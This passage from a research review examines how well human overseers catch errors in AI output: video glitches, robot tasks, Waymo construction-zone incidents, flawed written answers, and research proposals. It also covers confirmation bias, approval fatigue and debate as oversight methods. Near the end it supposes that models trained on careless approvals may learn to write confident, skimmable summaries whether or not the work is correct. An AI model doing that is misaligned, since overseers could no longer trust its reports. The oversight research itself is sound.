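Different models also tended to fail in the same way. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. In one of Elorian's examples, a photograph of horses pulling a plough, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains were slack, but the reference answer is that they are taut. Shared failures make it harder to rely on one model to catch another's mistakes.

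However, the 80% figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because each question makes some error labels more likely than others. Almost any wrong answer about whether books fit on a shelf will count as misjudging size or fit. The models also had some different weaknesses. On the 27 questions about what someone could reach, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 59% at its highest setting and GPT-6 Astra passed 22%.

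### Space and number in tests made for children

Tests designed for children provide separate evidence on space and number. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada on six multiple-choice tasks. In the mental rotation task, a child sees a shape and chooses which of two others is the same shape rotated. The wrong option is a mirror image of the original.

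Every model, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored close to chance on mental rotation. The models also struggled with matrix reasoning, which involves choosing the missing picture in a three-by-three pattern. They were much better at vocabulary, maths and matching sentences to pictures. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the maths questions that Tan and colleagues used to compare item difficulty.

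The hardest maths questions for the models involved counting objects in a picture, while children struggled with multiplication and fractions. The counting weakness is probably mainly in the smaller models, since the two large ones had perfect scores. It resembles the models' trouble with the extra coin in Luo and colleagues' videos.

Tan and colleagues point out that special-purpose vision networks can be very good at rotating shapes, so the problem seems to lie in how vision-language models use images. They also shrank the images to 512 by 512 pixels and limited the length of the answers, which may have held the models back. GPT 5.3 is well behind the top models on the HSS leaderboard, so the study doesn't show whether the newest models can rotate shapes.

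Mental rotation matters in an overseer's ordinary checks, such as whether a part in a generated assembly diagram is the right one or its mirror image. A model that gets nearly every arithmetic problem right could still be guessing when it tells a part from its mirror image.

### How much the human score depends on the choice of questions

Twenty annotators supplied the human answers in HSS, apparently with one annotator per task. In that respect, the 93.1% is a better guide to what a lone overseer would achieve than the majority votes in IntPhys 2 are. The annotators said they were sure of 459 answers, of which 94% were correct, and unsure of 63, of which 86% were correct.

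The bigger problem is how the test's questions were selected. Task authors drafted 3,466 tasks, and three rounds of review cut these to 1,164, then 559, then 522. Reviewers could send a task back for editing or drop it if, for example, the question was ambiguous, the answer was already visible or people didn't all agree on the answer.

Keeping only the questions on which reviewers agree raises the human score even if nobody gets better at reading scenes. Suppose half of the draft questions are clear and half are unclear, and 95% of people give the author's answer to a clear question but only 60% do to an unclear one. A typical person would score about 78% on all the drafts. If a question is kept only when three independent reviewers all give the author's answer, 86% of the clear questions remain but only 22% of the unclear ones. A typical person would score about 88% on the remaining questions.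 A model whose mistakes had nothing to do with human disagreement would score the same before and after the selection, so the selection alone would widen the gap between people and the model by about ten points.

The real effect could be larger or smaller, because reviewers also rejected many tasks for other reasons. The test therefore can't show that people get 93% of their everyday inferences from pictures right, or that they lead the best models by 40 points in general. People would probably do worse on the discarded questions, which could shrink their lead.

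The way the questions were selected gives much less reason to doubt the models' low scores. Reviewers chose questions because people agreed on the answers, not because models failed them, and the best models still missed nearly half. So there are questions that most adults find easy and current models often get wrong.

Choosing questions that are easy for people also doesn't guarantee a large gap between people and models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test from November, consists of 544 prompts chosen to be simple for people and such that a model's failure would be surprising. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 86% when they had to succeed across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Many of the prompts are text, which favours models, and 73% of the wrong answers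 involved visual perception. The difference between this test and HSS suggests that the gap in HSS comes largely from the kind of visual question it uses.

People can also score low on tests that are considered easy for them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that people averaged 53% or less on one set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, since only about half of those who tried a typical puzzle solved it. "Human level" on such a test can mean anything from the average person's score to the share of tasks that at least someone can solve.

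Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that an answer is true. One HSS question asks who in a room is paying the least attention to a meeting. GPT-6 Astra chose a man looking at the camera, but the reference answer is a woman looking down, who could just as easily be taking notes. Another asks what caused a pile of debris. GPT-6 Astra suggested an earthquake, but the reference answer is that nobody can tell from the picture. Guo and colleagues accept that their questions about thoughts and feelings measure agreement with the annotators, who may come from a narrow range of backgrounds. Elorian, one of the two companies behind the test, develops visual reasoning models, according to Fast Company Middle East, so it also has a commercial interest in the gap between people and models.

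An overseer should therefore trust these intuitions more when there is an independent way to check them. A person who doubts a robot's report that a shelf is full can push the books together and see if there is room, but may only be offering a different guess when they dispute a model's meeting summary that describes someone as bored.

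## Which errors do people catch better when they check real AI output?

In tests, people catch errors in generated video better than AI models do, at least models from around the start of 2026. For robots and driverless cars, the evidence is mostly failures that a person could probably have noticed, with no measure of how often people would. In written work, people catch errors better in some material and models do in other material, and the people who do better than models are experts.

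A gap between people and models on a test such as IntPhys 2 or ConservationBench doesn't show which of them checks real AI output better. Half of the clips in IntPhys 2 contain an impossible event, whereas a deployed system may make one serious error in tens of thousands of cases. A checker may also have only seconds for each case. Developers train their systems partly on what people approve of, so the errors that remain are often ones that looked fine to somebody.

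### Generated video

Most studies of automatic video raters measure how closely a model's scores match people's scores for the same clips. *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with people's on 1,146 videos. The correlation was 0.54 for the clarity of the action, but only 0.37 for physical plausibility and 0.31 for continuity over time. At a correlation of 0.37, the model's scores account for about 14% of the variation in people's. *RoboWorM* (2026) also found that model judges had difficulty judging geometry and movement in generated robot videos.

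Models come closer to matching people on still images. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a model's ratings of relevance to the prompt and aesthetic quality tracked human ratings about as well as different people's ratings tracked each other. But the model was too lenient about visual defects such as unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts.

Some specialised raters are worse than general models. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) tested such raters on physics failures in software such as games and simulators. One detected no violations, while others flagged most videos. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) tested an automatic rater on film of real experiments and on generated versions. The rater barely separated the two, and for sliding books it scored the generated clips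 well above the real ones (82.8% against 40.0%). That is a clear mistake whatever people think of the clips, because the real footage shows books obeying physics.

Agreement figures can't show this kind of mistake. When human ratings are the correct answers, a model can't score higher than people, even if it notices real faults that they miss.

*Physion-Eval* comes closer to measuring people's lead over models, because its viewers could give wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of real clips and generated clips with clear glitches, each four to eight seconds long. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of a scene. People's lead was large on first-person clips and modest on third-person ones. Letting the models reason before answering hardly helped. On first-person clips from one generator, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's J (the hit rate minus the false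 alarm rate) from 2.6 to 4.1 points, while people scored 58.5.

The viewers got better at spotting errors as the events got faster. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 noticed almost nothing wrong in slow or moderately fast events, and improved somewhat on the fastest. In first-person clips, people did best when something broke, bent or mixed, and worst with heat, friction, liquids and loose grains. Their difficulty with liquids and grains fits the infant research, which found no early system for understanding either. That research doesn't explain why people did so well with soft materials, so this skill probably comes largely from years of handling dough and cloth.

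Two features of the study favored the viewers. The researchers kept only the 1,121 of 1,500 source videos whose generated versions had clear glitches, so the test was unlikely to include faults that only a machine could detect. Also, all the clips without faults were real footage. A viewer might have rejected a generated clip because it looked artificial, without seeing any physical fault, whereas an overseer usually has to separate good generated clips from bad ones. The instruction to pass doubtful clips had the opposite effect. The first-person gap is too wide for these features to explain easily, but the third-person gap might disappear in a stricter test.

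Glitches are also very common in generated video, so a checker that misses most of them will approve many flawed clips. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, trained annotators used slow-motion playback to examine 12,718 generated clips and found at least one glitch in 83.3% of the third-person clips. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4% of the flawed third-person clips. If a studio used it to filter 1,000 third-person clips like these, about 833 would be flawed. The model would approve some 620 of those and at most 167 sound ones, so nearly four out of five approved clips would contain a glitch.

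Simple measurements of motion may be a better alternative to a person than a language model is. Milkey and colleagues compared ten vision-language models with measurements such as whether a tracked object disappears in the middle of the frame. On their scale, where 0.5 is chance, the models averaged 0.58 at detecting whether a robot clip contained a violation. The motion measurements scored 0.70 without any language model, and adding them to a model brought the average to 0.72. A person who is much better than a chatbot at spotting vanished objects might therefore add much less to a chatbot with a motion tracker.

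Milkey and colleagues also found errors that common sense doesn't reveal. Some of their prompts specified a property that the first frame didn't show, for example that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. Annotators rated 47 of these clips as mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of them didn't reflect the stated property. One clip showed the tea pouring like water and got the top mark for plausibility. Another got the top mark because the robot barely moved. To catch such errors, an overseer has to compare the clip with the prompt as well as check whether it looks right.

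### Robots

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows what goes wrong when current language models act in a physical setting. The company, which benchmarks AI models, tested each model on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and a head camera. The model practised each task five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes.

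The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Success depended on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

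Anyone who walked into the room would notice that the laundry was still outside the machine, but an AI checker might be able to tell from one photograph taken at the end. People therefore don't necessarily have an edge in catching this error. Milkey and colleagues' models agreed with people much more on whether a robot had finished its task (0.71 on average) than on whether the clip was physically plausible (0.53).

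Other failures would be hard for a person to judge by eye. In the coffee task, at least 150 ml of water has to go through the dripper and at most 5% may spill. A person would notice a large spill, but probably couldn't tell a 4% spill from a 6% one. A scale under the cup would measure this more accurately than a person or a vision-language model could judge it.

People seem most likely to help by catching errors that happen partway through a task. A robot might drop a plate, pick it up and put it in the rack, and the final picture would look fine. That people catch such errors more often than current models is a guess based on the video studies. Artificial Analysis scored how well the models controlled the robot, but had no one monitor them.

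### Driverless cars in odd situations

Driverless cars, unlike generated video, rarely make serious errors. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the company's own count, reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

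The same cars have made mistakes that few human drivers would make. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice that Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, lists 13 cases from April and May. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo updated the software of all 3,871 affected vehicles in June. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three more cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes another car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they set up a blockade. California then barred Waymo from its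 freeways. Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

According to the recall notice, the system may not have recognised the construction zone in some cases, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding a different hazard. A person might help with either, but mostly by using knowledge learned after infancy, such as what a traffic cone means. The blockade is closer to intuitive psychology, because a driver who sees patrol cars holding back traffic infers that the officers want everyone to stay behind them.

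To be a useful overseer, a person has to be able to act on the errors they notice. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger who posted in May that his car had "blasted through cones" and that he had "felt utterly helpless". He saw the error at once but could not act on it.

A monitor who could intervene would see mostly uneventful cases. Waymo told SFist and others that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Over April and May that comes to about 610,000 passages, or one listed error in roughly 47,000. (The error rate on freeways must be higher, because the 10,000 appears to include ordinary streets.) If a monitor wrongly flagged just 1% of safe passages, there would be about 470 false alarms for every listed error. However, 12 of the 13 errors happened on just two days, so a monitor who caught the first one of the day might have been able to keep other cars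 away from the same closure.

Human help can also make things worse. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An oncoming Waymo car with nobody in it was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

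The car was responding correctly, with caution, until a human assistant overrode it. Drivers at the scene did no better, as five other vehicles also passed the bus. To answer the question, the assistant only had to read the lights and stop arms correctly, without inferring anything about hidden objects or what other people were thinking. The NTSB has not yet established why the assistant got it wrong.

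The crash studies compare Waymo's system with human drivers, so they don't measure what a human monitor adds. Monitoring differs from driving because it involves watching for rare mistakes, and attention tends to fade. Even the value of the help that Waymo's remote assistants already give is uncertain. Waymo stated in a filing with California's utilities regulator that nobody can always be certain the car needed the assistance to proceed unless an expert reviews each stop.

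### Flaws in written answers

Some studies of written work count the mistakes of both people and models. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected long answers with known errors in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. GPT-4 wrote many of the flawed answers or inserted errors into sound ones, and for some questions experts rewrote the errors to make them harder to spot. Five models from early 2025 or earlier then had to decide whether each answer, or each sentence, was correct and describe any error.

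The table shows how well experts did on the same judgements. Recchia and colleagues treat correct answers as the target, but the hit rates here are for catching flaws.

| Material | Expert hit rate | Expert false alarm rate | Expert d′ (derived) | Models of early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 44% | 8% | 1.3 | Almost all did better |
| Short Python programs | 98% | 1% | 4.4 | The best was about equal |
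| Arguments about those programs | 92% | 7% | 2.9 | The best was about equal |
| Legal arguments, by sentence | 82% | 4% | 2.7 | No large gap |
| Surgical arguments, by sentence | 90% | 9% | 2.6 | No large gap |
| Lojban arguments, by sentence | 87% | 1% | 3.4 | All did much worse |

On the medical questions, the clinician accepted 89 of 160 flawed answers. Lack of time can't be the main reason, since clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. They could also search the internet. The questions were hard, and Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose many that GPT-4 had got wrong. The questions also come from a public collection, so some may have been in the models' training data. Even so, a hospital could not assume that a doctor would find the flaw in a fluent, well-argued answer.

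Knowing how often the AI fails can change a checker's judgement. When the clinicians checked the last 170 medical questions, they knew that GPT-4 had got only 20% right. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the official answers rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, as a group, hardly changed.

Flagging an answer was often easier than explaining what was wrong with it. The medical expert's description of the error matched the reference description in only 34% of flawed answers. In one set of programming arguments, the verdict on the program was right but the reasoning was faulty. There the experts' descriptions matched in just 26% of cases, and models did poorly too. People and models both seem to relax when a conclusion is correct. (Some of these mismatches may reflect different ways of describing an error, since the experts often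 disagreed with each other, and another AI model judged whether the models' descriptions matched.)

Lojban was the one subject where experts clearly beat every model. The main reviewer had used the language since 2009 and chaired the committee that defines it. The experts' lead came from long study rather than innate expectations about grammar, and from the small amount of Lojban text available to train models. All the models in the study are well over a year old, so the lead may not have lasted.

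### Judging research proposals

In a more recent study, people did better than models on a judgement with no clear right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers independently scored the proposals for each question, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. On the final test's 92 pairs of proposals, Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another researcher.

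The 77% is an indirect estimate. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from a researcher in the other discussion pair, then checked whether these scores put the two proposals in the same order. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The selection of pairs also raised the human figure, as it did in Humanity's Sixth Sense. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, and only pairs at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the discussion, agreement was just 53%. The test shows that models miss differences that are clear to experts, but it gives little evidence about the many proposals experts disagree on. It also can't show that the experts are right, because nobody has done the proposed research and compared the results.

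Models may do badly because, when both proposals answer the same question, they focus too much on how well each one answers it. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of this. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 69%. If those 74 were part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. A different prompt might fix part of the problem.

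Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. There were so few pairs that each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the models' ranking means little. The researchers' advantage comes from years of work in the field, and an overseer with only common sense would presumably do no better than the models.

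### When nobody looks

People can't catch errors in work they don't check, so coverage can matter more than skill. If a person catches 95% of the errors in the records they read but reads only one record in a hundred, they will find about 1% of all the errors. A model that reads every record and catches only half of the errors will find far more. Someone who watched a random 1% of Waymo's construction-zone passages in April and May would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of seeing any of the 13 listed errors. Even people who are much better than a model at spotting errors will miss most of them if they check a small sample, unless something directs them to the right cases.

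### Error types, graded by evidence

In the table, "measured human lead" means a study compared people and models on the same AI output and people did better. "Inferred" means people did better on a test that did not involve checking AI output, or a model's ratings differed from people's. "No lead shown" covers near-ties and cases supported only by incident reports. "Model lead" means models did better than the people in the study.

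| Type of error | Grade | Evidence | Where a human lead would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in generated video pass through each other, vanish or deform wrongly | Measured human lead | Zhang and colleagues; large for first-person clips, modest for third-person; models of around the start of 2026 | Common sense |
| Ungrammatical Lojban | Measured human lead | Recchia and colleagues; models of early 2025 | Expertise |
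| Choosing the weaker of two safety research proposals | Measured human lead | Baig and colleagues; models up to August 2026 | Expertise |
| Unreadable text and edge glitches in generated images | Inferred | *ImagenWorld*; a model was more lenient than people | Common sense and reading |
| A hidden object or an amount has changed | Inferred | IntPhys 2 and ConservationBench; mostly models of 2025 | Common sense |
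| Wrong judgement of fit, reach or depth in a scene | Inferred | Humanity's Sixth Sense; models of late 2026 | Common sense |
| A robot ignores what its owner can see | Inferred | The Director Task; models of mid-2026, one of which made no errors | Common sense |
| A car enters a closed lane or passes a police blockade | No lead shown | NHTSA and ABC News; incident reports only | Learned conventions and common sense |
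| A character in a written story acts on a secret nobody told them | No lead shown | Written false-belief tests; GPT-4 already matched adults | None expected |
| Bugs in short programs | No lead shown | Recchia and colleagues; the best model about equalled experts | Expertise |
| Flawed answers to hard medical exam questions | Model lead | Recchia and colleagues; almost all models beat a single clinician | Expertise |

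## When do the same intuitions mislead an overseer?

Common sense misleads many people about the path of a simple moving object when they work from a diagram. It is also a poor guide to the abilities of AI systems, because most people expect an AI's strengths and weaknesses to resemble a person's. Overseers may also fail to use sound intuitions, because seeing the AI's answer or approving hundreds of routine actions can weaken their judgement. Researchers have proposed many remedies but have tested only a few on people who check AI output.

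### Wrong beliefs about motion

When a ball rolls out of a curved tube lying flat on a table, it travels in a straight line because nothing pushes it sideways. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, asked university students to draw the paths of objects in problems like this. Over half of the students had serious misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses. Many expected an object to follow a curved path even with no force acting on it.

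An overseer with this belief might reject a correct diagram from an AI model and approve a wrong one. People do not reliably outgrow the belief. *Development of intuitive theories of motion* (Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt, 1986) found that preschoolers did as well as college students on the curved-tube problem, while school-aged children did worse than both.

How often people make this error depends heavily on how the problem is presented. In Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, adults were better at recognising the correct path when they saw the ball move than when they saw still pictures. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people were also more accurate when they had to catch a real ball coming out of a tube. Familiarity helps too, as fewer people expect a curved path when the tube is a garden hose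 with water running through it. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* argues that people's physical judgements are inconsistent across tasks rather than across physical principles.

People's success at judging generated video therefore doesn't extend to every physical question. An overseer will probably judge a clip of the ball well, but should do the calculation or ask for an animation when checking a diagram or written solution about the same ball.

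### Expecting a human profile of abilities

Human abilities tend to go together, so it makes sense to trust someone who can solve a calculus problem with simple sums. People apply the same reasoning to AI systems, where it is much less reliable. In Tan and colleagues' tests, for example, the models that answered maths questions almost perfectly were close to guessing when they had to recognise a rotated shape.

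*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is an early measurement of this habit. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They often did when the questions seemed related, sometimes wrongly. For example, people who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong.

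Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well such judgements would match the real performance of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable, did best if people relied on a model whenever they thought it at least 50% likely to be right, but worst if they required 99%, because people were too confident in it where it performed poorly. The differences at 99% were small, and all eight models are now obsolete, but a newer model could mislead people in the same way.

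*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) explains the habit with a simple model in which people assume that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They therefore take success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability.

Suppose an overseer thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI would solve 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak AI would solve 80% and 10%. If the AI solves a hard task, the probability that it is strong rises to 86%, and the overseer should expect it to solve 93% of easy tasks. If it fails an easy task instead, that probability drops to 20%, and its expected success rate on hard tasks falls from 35% to 20%. These estimates assume that the tasks people find hard are also harder for the AI.

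Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT on 414 school maths problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success had no relation to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people found harder. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' confidence in ChatGPT fell by about three points, roughly half the six-and-a-half-point fall in their confidence in a randomly chosen person.

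Experience did not fully correct the habit. In a second experiment, 117 people assigned each of 60 tasks to an AI or a human and learned the result each time. The AI was better at the hard tasks and worse at the easy ones, so the best policy was to split the work. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34% of participants ended up giving it every task, compared with only 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

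The same reasoning can make people distrust a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install one is a more understandable mistake than an answer about baby food. Although most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, only 39% of participants who saw the stranger kind of mistake asked for a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind.

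In a newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found no clear effect of this kind. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward for a correct diagram. More errors lowered the average bid from 27 cents to 21, but bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw errors on hard ones (25 cents). Participants had just seen a summary of the tool's results, which may have made them rely less on intuition. If so, giving overseers a running record of an AI's errors could help them.

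Trust also spreads between unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. It was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. People who ended one task ten points more confident in the assistant started the next one three to four points more confident. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate that probability theory prescribes. Some carry-over is reasonable, because performance on one task is some evidence of a system's general quality. But an overseer who has just seen the assistant do well with pictures may trust its grammar checks too much and be slow to notice that they are unreliable.

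People make a similar assumption about what an AI will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 people made choices about risk, waiting, sharing money and strategy, then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected the AI to choose as they had, about as strongly as they expected other people to. Those with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

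GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may choose more like people do. But He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own preferences onto whichever model they use. They also show mathematically that improving an AI's alignment can leave such users worse off, because those users may then delegate decisions they should have kept. An overseer who assumes that an agent shares their aims may likewise excuse an ambiguous action they should have questioned.

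### Seeing the AI's answer first

An overseer has to read an AI's answer to check it, which risks confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports an existing belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined this in two studies in *Confirmation bias*. Both used two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban whose answers participants were unlikely to know. The AI's initial answer was right for three quarters of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

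In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave an answer and a probability that it was right, talked to GPT-3.5, and revised their answer. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% if they had accepted the model's initial answers.

Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall. It did help on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. In 72 cases, someone reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would fail against an AI that was consistently wrong.

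The second study gave people more time and better pay. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and its argument for it, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. About half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer.

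| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Read GPT-4's answer, then research it | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's list of research questions | 73% |
| Research without any AI answer (ten people) | 73% |
| Accept every GPT-4 answer | 75% |

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Offering the second wave of participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of an answer whenever they confirmed any of the claims in its argument, even though a wrong answer can contain many true claims.

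This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate it. Web pages may also mislead people on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and the ten people who never saw its answers were no more accurate on average than the 106 who did. However, two of those ten got 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106.

The findings matter for *debate*, a proposed form of oversight in which two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Debate depends on true arguments being more persuasive than false ones. Recchia and colleagues infer that judges who know or can guess which answer the AI favours may lean towards it before the debate starts.

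They also argue that earlier tests may overstate how well debate works. Those tests compared debate with a single AI adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always trusted the adviser would score 50%. An adviser that chooses its own side and is right 75% of the time is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using debate or a similar method had beaten an adviser based on a modern frontier model. Reading arguments for both answers resembles a one-round debate, so its apparent benefit when the model was wrong is mildly encouraging.

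Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. The gain may therefore have come largely from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. A common sense prior could help an overseer in the same way, but only while the model lacks it.

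*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an error in which people override an AI, instead of deferring to it, when it confidently and correctly accuses someone. Participants who believed they could outperform the model tended to depart further from its scores.

### Why attention fades

AI agents often ask their users to approve individual actions as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving actions without paying close attention. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. As users follow the work less closely, they become less able to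 step in when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Rare errors can lower the hit rate even of a checker who never gets tired. A checker who catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs when half of all outputs are flawed has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.56. If only 1% of outputs are flawed and the checker still wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, the best policy is to flag an output only when the evidence against it is overwhelming. The false alarm rate then falls to about 0.1%, but the hit rate falls to about 30%. The checker's sensitivity is unchanged, but the criterion is stricter because approving is nearly always right. An organisation can counter this by treating a missed error as far more serious than a false alarm. Fatigue is a separate problem because it lowers d′.

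Careless approvals may also affect later models if developers treat approval as evidence of good work during training. Those models may learn to produce confident, easy-to-skim summaries whether or not the work is correct.

Mitchell and colleagues argue a position rather than report an experiment. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts, so it doesn't show how quickly an overseer's hit rate falls over a day of approvals. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a long plan.

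Common sense may survive long use of AI better than professional skill does, since people practise it all day outside work. Spelke also describes core knowledge as automatic. But even an automatic reaction, such as noticing a hand pass through a wall, happens only if the overseer is looking.

### What might help

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer doesn't become an anchor. All the participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies did this, and they still moved towards the AI's wrong answers. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, so they can't show whether it reduced this shift.

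In a direct test of help from the AI itself, GPT-4's research questions brought no overall benefit. In the first wave of participants, they lowered accuracy from 74% to 72%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

Pooling several raters' judgments works well when their mistakes are independent. But if most people make the same mistake, the pooled answer is wrong more often than a single person's. Suppose 45% of people can correctly draw the path of the ball from the curved tube. A majority vote of three people will be right about 43% of the time, and a vote of 101 people only about 16%. The same could happen if all the raters have read the same persuasive wrong answer.

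Giving more weight to confident raters helps only if they are more often right. The annotators for Humanity's Sixth Sense were somewhat more accurate when they felt sure. But in Recchia and colleagues' second study, research also made people more confident in wrong answers, so weighting by confidence could have amplified the AI's mistakes.

AISI lists pooling and confidence weighting as open questions for training AI models. The weights could apply to single judgements or to whole raters, so that people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy would count for less. AISI also asks whether discussion between raters would help, and whether giving them more time to reflect is worth getting fewer judgements. Extra time may be wasted on very easy and very hard cases, and nobody knows whether raters of AI output allocate their time sensibly. AISI also wants trials of ways to keep auditors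 alert when failures are rare.

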